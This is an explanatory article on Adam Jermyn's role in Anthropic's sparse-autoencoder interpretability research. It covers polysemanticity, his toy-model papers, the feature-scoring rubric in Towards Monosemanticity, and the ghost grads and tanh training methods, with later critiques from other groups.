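# Adam Jermyn's contributions to Anthropic's dictionary learning and monosemanticity work

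## What problem were sparse autoencoders meant to solve, and how did Jermyn come to it?

Adam Jermyn is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and has worked there on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team used sparse autoencoders to break the internal activity of language models into parts that people can understand. Jermyn was one of five core contributors to the first large paper from this work, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Jermyn also led two sections of its 2024 sequel, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and wrote or co-wrote several of the informal notes the team publishes between papers.

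Jermyn came to the subject from astrophysics. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists a physics degree from Caltech and a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* adds a fellowship at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022, spent mostly studying how stars evolve, followed by a period of independent research on AI safety. Jermyn writes on a personal website that the change of field came from believing that advanced AI will soon be a transformative technology and wanting the transformation to go well.

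### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neural network computes with neurons, units that each output a number called an activation. Studying a network by asking what makes each neuron fire often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues trained, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer cannot tell from that neuron alone which of these things it is responding to.

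One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Here, a feature is a direction that represents one concept or pattern in the model's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference is rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because sparse features rarely occur together. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), had shown that small networks learn this arrangement when the useful features are sparse in the training data.

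Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Even a network with no more features than neurons will have them if its feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) develops this explanation from the linear algebra of changing coordinates. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the starting weights alone could produce polysemantic neurons, even when the network had spare capacity. The remedy for both misalignment and superposition is to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful neurons.

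### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning, a general method for this, describes data as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Here the data are activation vectors that researchers collect from one layer while the model processes text. When the dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, many different sums give the same vector, and only the requirement that few directions be active at once narrows the choice. The exact version of this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

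Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before settling on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. They chose it because it can train on billions of examples and because they worried that the classical methods were too strong. A language model is certainly not solving NP-hard problems in each layer, so a powerful solver might find features that the model cannot use. An SAE has much the same structure as the layer it studies, so it should be similarly powerful.

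An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets, or biases. Each column of W_d is one feature direction, of length 1. The list f is usually longer than x, because the point is to find more features than there are neurons. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over the data:

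loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up for sparsity. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would not make it any sparser.

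A simple example has two neurons and three features, whose directions are unit vectors 120° apart, so the dot product of any two different directions is −½. The biases are zero, and each row of the encoder equals the matching feature direction. If only the first feature is active, with size 2, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which correctly gives the size of each of the three features, and the decoder returns the original two-neuron vector exactly.

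If the first two features are both active at size 1, each contributes 1 to its own reading and −½ to the other's. The encoder therefore recovers both at 0.5, and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. If all three features are active at size 1, their vectors cancel and both neurons are at zero. No decoder could distinguish this from no features being active, so the method depends on sparsity.

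### Jermyn's toy models of 2022

Jermyn was working on polysemanticity by 2022, at first from the side of theory. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among features that matter to different degrees. Jermyn was the third of five authors, with the Flatiron Institute as affiliation. They define the capacity of feature i, whose direction vector is w_i, as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

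C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

In the example with three directions, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three add up to 2, the number of neurons. To minimize the loss, each feature should receive capacity until giving it a little more would reduce the loss no more than giving that capacity to another feature. The most important features then get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions.

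Sharing also requires sparsity. In the version of the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how prone a quantity is to rare extreme values, exceeds 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing is possible only when p is below 0.6. Denser features each get a full dimension or none. The contribution statement credits Jermyn, Sachan and Buck Shlegeris with the framework for allocating capacity, and lists Jermyn among those who derived the exact solution and wrote the paper.

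A second paper was much more Jermyn's own project. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked whether one could train a network to have monosemantic neurons. They generated data from 512 artificial features, each present in one sample in 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random projection compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover the original 512. Because they had made the features, they could check what every neuron responded to. They presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

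Networks that differed only in learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training, reached the same loss with very different internal structures. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for a majority of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons all had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is fairly strong, which helps because weak signals are mostly interference from other features.

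Jermyn used the observation to design a training method that starts the biases near −1, lets them decay slowly until neurons begin to fire, and switches the decay off for the second half of training. On this task, the method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate the team showed, and the loss was no worse. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, a penalty that SAEs later applied to features, worked about as well.

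The method was fragile even in toy models. When the task was to compute absolute values, a negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or slow decay. When the average sample contained about twice as many active features as the input had dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. According to the contribution statement, Jermyn designed the toy model, ran the basic experiments, devised the bias method and did most of the writing, while Nicholas Schiefer helped spot the link between bias and monosemanticity. Chris Olah offered encouragement and suggested the comparison with L1, according to the acknowledgements. Schiefer and Olah later coauthored *Towards Monosemanticity* with Jermyn.

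### Why the team gave up on monosemantic training

If the result had carried over to language models, researchers could have trained interpretable models directly. Anthropic's team spent a significant amount of time trying to do this. They expected that such models might perform badly, but thought even a poor one would be valuable for research. They forced activations to be sparse during training, to the point where only one neuron could fire at a time. This ruled out superposition, which requires combinations of active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

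Brian Chen ran these experiments and then produced the counterexample that explains them. In it, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together. Each feature determines the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model must predict. Language models are trained on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

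If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases it splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

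Under squared error, however, the same two arrangements tie, because the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer is exactly ½ for both. Monosemantic and polysemantic solutions had also tied in Jermyn's toy networks, which were trained on squared error. Bricken and colleagues reported that the tie did not seem to hold in later, more realistic tests, and attributed it to the particular task Jermyn had chosen. Jermyn drafted that paper with Olah and Joshua Batson, so he was partly correcting his own earlier work.

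A single neuron is weak evidence for a claim about all language models, and the claim depends largely on Chen's trained networks, which were also small. Those networks did show worse problems than the counterexample. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chen and Olah described a one-layer model in which they had removed the path that lets information bypass the neurons. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" after a weak firing and "acy" after a strong one, so the neuron's meaning depended on how strongly it fired. Chen and Olah thought this was even harder to untangle than superposition. An SAE avoids the pressure from cross-entropy because it trains on squared error and works on the activations of a finished model.

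### First attempts on handwritten digits

Dictionary learning also went poorly at first. The team first tried it on small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, because they expected these to be easier than a language model. This work preceded the switch to language models, but the account of it appeared in January 2024, with Jermyn as first author alongside Adly Templeton, Batson, Trenton Bricken and Olah. Such a classifier is easy to interpret when it has no hidden layer, since each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons look inscrutable, and the team knew of no mechanistic explanation of how even these tiny networks work. They wanted to know whether dictionary learning could find sparse features there.

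They ran a variety of algorithms with many settings on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The features they found often looked interpretable. Each matched a digit, and often several features represented slightly different ways of drawing the same digit. A feature for "0" also raised the network's score for "0". This suggested that the networks match images against templates, which would suit superposition well, since an image shows only one digit and the templates rarely compete. They found no features for parts of digits, such as loops or edges.

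Jermyn and the other authors were unsure whether they had found the network's own features or just clusters of similar images. They found no "elbow", a dictionary size beyond which the reconstruction error stops falling quickly, which they had hoped would hint at the true number of features. To get the error low they needed either a dictionary about as large as the dataset or many active features per image, which would give up the sparsity that justifies the method. Their best evidence was that the feature directions, multiplied by the network's output weights, favoured the correct digits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average of many correctly classified zeros would probably favour the correct digit too.

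The byline does not show who did which part of the MNIST work. The contribution statement of *Towards Monosemanticity* names Jermyn among seven people who ran early dictionary-learning experiments on toy problems and small MNIST models. It credits Bricken with first implementing sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and arguing for them.

Other researchers were also working on SAEs. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had used one to find a large set of features in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on the method while Anthropic still considered it one of several options. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated that work. Smith then studied a six-layer model, in which one feature detected dollar signs in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Cunningham scored that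 model's features with an automated method and found them substantially more interpretable than its neurons. Cunningham and colleagues released the resulting manuscript shortly before Anthropic's October 2023 paper.

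## What did Jermyn do in "Towards Monosemanticity"?

The team next studied a very small language model. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of public text. They then trained SAEs on about 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They focused most of their detailed analysis on one dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron. They chose a one-layer model partly because it makes a feature's effect on the output easy to calculate. An active feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token roughly in proportion to its activation, and the feature's logit weights give the size of the effect for each token.

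The paper has 24 authors. According to its contribution statement, Jermyn worked mostly on judging and explaining the features, while Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton did the research on the autoencoder. Jermyn and Nick Turner wrote the rubric for judging whether a feature is interpretable, and Jermyn did the scoring. Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Chris Olah analyzed feature splitting, drafted most of the manuscript, and made the diagrams with Shan Carter. Jermyn also contributed to the early experiments on toy problems and digits.

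### Scoring features by hand

The paper's most detailed evidence comes from four features, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols). The team admitted it picked these because they were easy to analyze. To find out whether the typical feature was interpretable, the team needed to score a random sample, and it trusted no metric more than human judgment.

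The annotator first interprets a feature, using the tokens on which it fires and the next tokens it makes more likely, and then gives five ratings, which add up to the score. The last column below is an invented example for a feature that seems to fire on base64.

| What the annotator rates | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 |
| Whether the tokens with high activation fit it | 0–5 | 4 (one is part of a web address) |
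| Whether the tokens it makes more likely fit it | 0–3 | 2 (a few are ordinary word fragments) |
| Whether any that don't fit have clearly smaller weights | 0–1 | 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 2 (base64 in general, not one kind of it) |
| Total | 0–14 | 12 |

The ranges add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because an explanation can get the point for clearly smaller weights only if some of the promoted tokens don't fit, and it then loses a point in the row above.

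Jermyn scored features and neurons blind. The team's earlier work had concentrated on the examples that activate a unit most, but many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in those examples, and their other meanings appear only at lower activations. To avoid this problem, the team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately against the interpretation of the whole unit.

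The Arabic feature shows how much activation level can matter. Arabic script made up 98% of tokens where the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those where it was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the script's 0.13% share of the training text.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Among features, higher intervals matched the interpretations better than lower ones, which the team thought might mean that some learned directions were at a slight angle to the right ones.

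A gap of 12 points out of 14 is too large to be explained by small scoring errors, but the study was limited. Jermyn, who helped write both the paper and the rubric, was the only annotator, so the study could not measure agreement between annotators. Each unit contributed about two and a half intervals, and intervals from the same unit are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 162 units than to 412 intervals. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a jumble of unrelated examples suggests that the unit is a neuron.

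The rubric also covers only part of what people mean by monosemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several current criteria, and a unit can meet some without meeting others. Jermyn's scores bear on whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether its effects, as seen in the logit weights, make sense. They do not test whether the unit fires every time its concept appears, or whether it could be split into smaller parts. Most later criticism of SAE features has been about these two properties.

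### Automated scores and the random-weights control

Hand scoring is slow, so the team also had Claude do a version of it, using a system built by Bricken, Cem Anil, Carson Denison and Amanda Askell. Claude read examples of a feature's activations and wrote an explanation. In a separate session, it used only the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 60 new texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations, and features scored significantly better than neurons. Claude also used the explanations to pick out which tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

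High scores could reflect patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model learned. To check this, Templeton shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the same values. The team then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Most of the others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them.

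In the activation-prediction test, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. The shuffled model had more features that fire on only one token, which are very easy to explain and predict. Jermyn's manual scores were higher for the real model. The team attributed this to the rubric's questions about promoted tokens, on which a shuffled model's features score zero because their effects on the output are meaningless. Without those points, a feature can score at most 11, which is below the real model's median of 12. The manual method's advantage therefore came largely from examining how features affect the output, which can also be automated. When Claude had to identify promoted tokens, its accuracy for the shuffled model was at chance.

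Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. They gave a scoring model an explanation of each feature and text with some tokens marked, and it judged whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. Trained and randomized models often received similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. But in later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the randomized models' features still responded to only one or a few.

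Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as finding that automated scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The paper did find this in its test on promoted tokens, but its appendix reports that scores based on activations did not distinguish them, so Heap and colleagues' result extends the earlier one. They conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

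*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related check that randomizes part of the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder came within 3–8% of fully trained ones at identifying concepts from small groups of features.

### How features split

Jermyn's other analysis concerned feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

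One of the three features responded more strongly to letters and another to digits, though at first the three seemed to duplicate one another, which looked like a fault. The letter and digit features promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature promoted further digits much less. This makes sense because the tokenizer normally merges two digits in a row into a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit.

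The third feature had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This was the clue that it fired on base64 that encodes ASCII, or ordinary plain text. Its top examples contained stretches that decode into readable characters, unlike those of the other two features. Because the method does not need a list of concepts in advance, it could find a distinction that nobody on the team had thought to look for.

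Feature splitting also explained some features that had seemed pointless. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model didn't need to use neurons for this, because it has simpler ways to predict what follows a particular token. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output.

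In mathematical and scientific text, some features split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, but others merged, so the links between dictionaries did not form a tree. The smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted general words like "denominator" and "remainder". A larger one had a version for machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Other narrow features covered abstract algebra, with "quotient" and "subgroup", and field theory, with "gauge" and "Lagrangian". To link features across dictionaries, the team compared the activations of each pair on the tokens where one feature fired, then on the tokens where the other fired, and kept the higher similarity. They drew a link wherever that similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram readable, so the diagram's exact shape should not carry much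 weight.

### The conjecture about ideal features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealized set of features if given a large enough dictionary. Many of these features would cluster in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A dictionary too small to hold them all would return broader features that cover about the same space. The contribution statement credits Jermyn, Batson and Olah with the analysis of feature splitting but does not show who proposed the conjecture.

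If the conjecture is right, finding the "correct" number of features matters less than it seems. A small dictionary summarizes what a larger one shows in more detail, so researchers could start with broad features and study finer ones where needed. The team did not consider this settled, noting that some features might form continuous families, in which case there would be no correct number.

The team also saw another possible explanation for some of the narrow features. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The model might really represent "the in physics" as one thing, which would let it predict the next word more sharply than adding up separate effects for "the" and for physics. Or the L1 penalty might be favoring a combined feature because one active feature is penalized less than two. The team thought the first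 explanation was at least partly true.

### Features with holes in them

The L1 penalty turned out to cause a worse problem than narrow features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this problem feature absorption. They studied SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B model and found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did this fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81 out of 1, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

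The L1 penalty favors absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and both are present at size 1. An SAE with one feature for each has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn a single feature for "short" that points halfway between the two directions. This feature rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with S, but the general "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short".

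Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They didn't think ordinary splitting was necessarily a problem. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with a capital and a lowercase L, and both were easy to find and understand. With absorption, a feature fails to fire on some tokens where it should. Researchers using Jermyn's rubric can't see those failures, because they look only at the tokens on which the feature fires.

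In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), the Arabic script feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The team interpreted this as several features jointly representing the script.

Absorption is a problem for the conjecture because it can happen even when an SAE has enough features. Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known features and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and a dictionary of exactly four features. The SAE recovered the true features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one. In SAEs trained on real models, larger dictionaries tended to show more absorption.

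### Do larger dictionaries approach a true set?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the conjecture more directly. They asked whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Features that resembled an existing one usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Features without a close match tended to reduce it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. On the small GPT-2 model, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to "make sure". This weakens the idea that a small dictionary captures the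 same things as a large one in less detail, since it leaves some of them out.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 features. It broke down a feature for Einstein into science, fame, Germany and words starting with E. These combinations accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that features in large dictionaries are often compounds, and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

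The completeness experiment is the more damaging of the two. The 2023 conjecture already predicted that related features would have similar directions, so finding shared components does not rule out "Einstein" as a feature the model uses. The components also leave almost half of the variation unexplained. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not use the very large dictionaries that the conjecture is about.

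If the training penalty is what removes broad features, changing the training should bring them back. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one, like Russian dolls. The main part of the loss is a sum of reconstruction errors:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features, and the sum runs over several values of m. The first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own, so they have to be general. If a general feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" because a later feature covers that name, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "Lily" badly. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the feature for female words had stopped firing on "Lily" in this way.

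On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones, with slightly lower reconstruction accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that they do not remove absorption entirely. Other researchers have adopted the idea. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses it. The success of Matryoshka SAEs suggests that models often do have the broad features that disappear from large dictionaries, and that the usual SAE training hides them.

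The strongest support for the 2023 conjecture came in October 2026. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assumed that a true set of features exists and that each text uses only a few of them. They proved that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, the same range as in 2023. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger sizes.

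Peng and colleagues also found cases where a broad feature, such as one for text beginning with "a", disappeared as the dictionary grew and later returned. However, their smaller SAEs could use only 32 features per text, while the largest could use 128. When they let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the feature no longer disappeared. They concluded that splitting may be mainly a result of forcing SAEs to be too sparse. If so, the 2023 team was right that dictionary size matters less than it seems, but their conjecture gave too little weight to the strength of the sparsity penalty.

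The same experiments are evidence against using a small dictionary as a summary. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate features for these. A broad feature in a small dictionary may therefore mix things that share little more than a word, which is the kind of polysemanticity that SAEs were supposed to remove.

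## How were the autoencoders trained and scaled, and what did Jermyn add?

In their 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues focused most closely on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They found that 168 of these were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from its analysis. In very large dictionaries, more than half the features could be dead. A dead feature takes as much compute to train as a live one and contributes nothing, so the team had to keep features alive to apply the method to large models. Jermyn worked on this problem in early 2024, and on a related fault in the L1 penalty.

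### Why features die

Let z be the encoder's output for one feature before ReLU. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the weight changes. Whenever the feature fires, the L1 penalty pushes z down. The reconstruction error pushes z up only if the feature's direction helps to rebuild the model's activations. If it doesn't help, z can sink below zero for every input. ReLU outputs zero for any negative z, so moving z from −3 to −2.9 doesn't change the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and training no longer pushes z down or back up.

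Ultralow-density features were more puzzling. When the team plotted how often each feature fired, many dictionaries showed two clusters. In one dictionary, features in the first cluster fired on about one token in 10 million, and those in the second on about one in 100,000. Almost none of the features in the first cluster were interpretable, while almost all of those in the second were. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half of the features formed a rarely firing cluster. The encoder weights of these rare features all pointed in nearly the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired together.

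In Anthropic's February 2024 update, Templeton, Batson and Tom Henighan suggested that these features had never learned a useful direction. Each time such a feature fires, the gradient pushes it to fire less, which drives most of its encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weights are on a few neurons that are always weakly active. The 2023 SAE subtracted a fixed offset from its input, so these neurons supplied a nearly constant value, and weights of the opposite sign acted as an extra negative bias. All the failing features ended up with similar weights on these neurons, which is why they point in the same direction. On this account, ultralow-density features are close to dying and don't represent some obscure concept in the model. This fits a 2023 observation that longer training killed more of them.

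### Restarting dead features

The 2023 remedy was resampling, which the contribution statement credits to Trenton Bricken and Templeton. It restarts dead features where the SAE is performing badly. They did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of one million steps:

1. Find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
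3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be picked.
4. For each dead feature, pick an input this way, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its bias to zero.
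6. Clear the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients for every weight and bias that changed.

A restarted feature has small encoder weights, so it fires only weakly at first and disturbs the rest of the SAE less. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting features at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if the team resampled too often.

### Ghost grads

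Anthropic's January 2024 update presented an alternative called ghost grads, with Jermyn and Templeton as its only authors. Instead of restarting dead features a few times, it gives them an artificial gradient throughout training. The method treats a feature as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens, and adds an extra term to the loss:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂, the part of the activation vector that it failed to rebuild.
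2. Run it again using only the dead features, with eᶻ in place of ReLU, to get an output g.
3. Scale g to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between r and the scaled g.
5. Scale this error to match the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The exponential gives dead features a gradient where ReLU gives none. At z = −3, ReLU has a value and slope of zero, while the exponential has a value and slope of about 0.05. The scaling in step 3 means that training tends to increase z. If the dead features' combined output points roughly towards r, it is too short, so the error falls when they activate more. Training therefore raises z until the feature can fire normally again, and also turns its direction towards r. The scale factors are treated as constants, because otherwise the rescaling would cancel any increase in the features' activations.

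Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, and often none. They performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but Jermyn and Templeton argued that this was often worth it, because more than half of the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. For example, a dictionary of 1 million features with 60% dead has 400,000 live ones. Training a dictionary of 400,000 features with ghost grads, with none dead, would take about as much computation as training an ordinary dictionary of 800,000. The two methods would take about the same computation per live feature if resampling left half of the features dead.

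### How ghost grads fell out of use

The following month, Tom Conerly reported a bug in the team's code. It had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so all of them received the artificial gradient. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. He said the team did not understand well when or why the method helped.

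In Anthropic's March update, Templeton, Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Henighan withdrew several earlier recommendations because bug fixes and other changes had improved training so much that the recommended techniques no longer gave meaningful gains. The team added notes to its January and February posts on ghost grads to refer readers to this change.

The most informative test came from Google DeepMind. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan compared the methods on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. Rajamanoharan measured how much of its performance the language model kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, at a given average number of active features. Ghost grads kept features alive and beat training with no remedy for dead features, but typically did worse than resampling.

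Rajamanoharan traced the weakness to the method's scaling, which fixes the total size of the dead features' output and so makes each dead feature's gradient inversely proportional to the number of dead features. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that are dead corrected this and made ghost grads competitive with resampling.

This may also explain the helpful bug. Treating every feature as dead at the start spreads the gradient over all of them, so each gets a smaller share. Rajamanoharan found no further benefit from doing so once the scaling was corrected. Training also slowed less than Jermyn and Templeton had estimated. Each update took 50% longer, and total training time rose by about half that or less. Google DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

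The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because Jermyn and Templeton compared SAEs with equal numbers of live features, while Rajamanoharan compared them at equal sparsity. The January results also probably included the bug, which improved the original method. Still, the replication covered more models and identified a specific flaw, so it is the better guide to how well the method works. Jermyn and Templeton were right that a gradient can revive dead features, but the one they used was poorly scaled.

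### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

Jermyn's other training project that winter concerned live features. The L1 penalty is meant to switch off unnecessary features, but it also reduces the activations of the necessary ones, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is present at size a, and the SAE must choose an activation f of zero or more that minimizes

(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. Every activation is therefore too small by λ/2, and features with a < λ/2 switch off. In the 2023 dictionary of 4,096 features, replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The team came to believe that this shrinkage partly caused such losses.

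Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Bricken tried replacing the L1 penalty with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. Near zero, this penalty has slope A, so it pushes a barely active feature toward zero as strongly as an L1 penalty with λ = A would. For large f, its slope is almost zero, so it barely shrinks the activation. The table compares the best values of f when λ = A = 2 and B = 1.

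| Size of the feature | Activation with L1 | Activation with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.00 |

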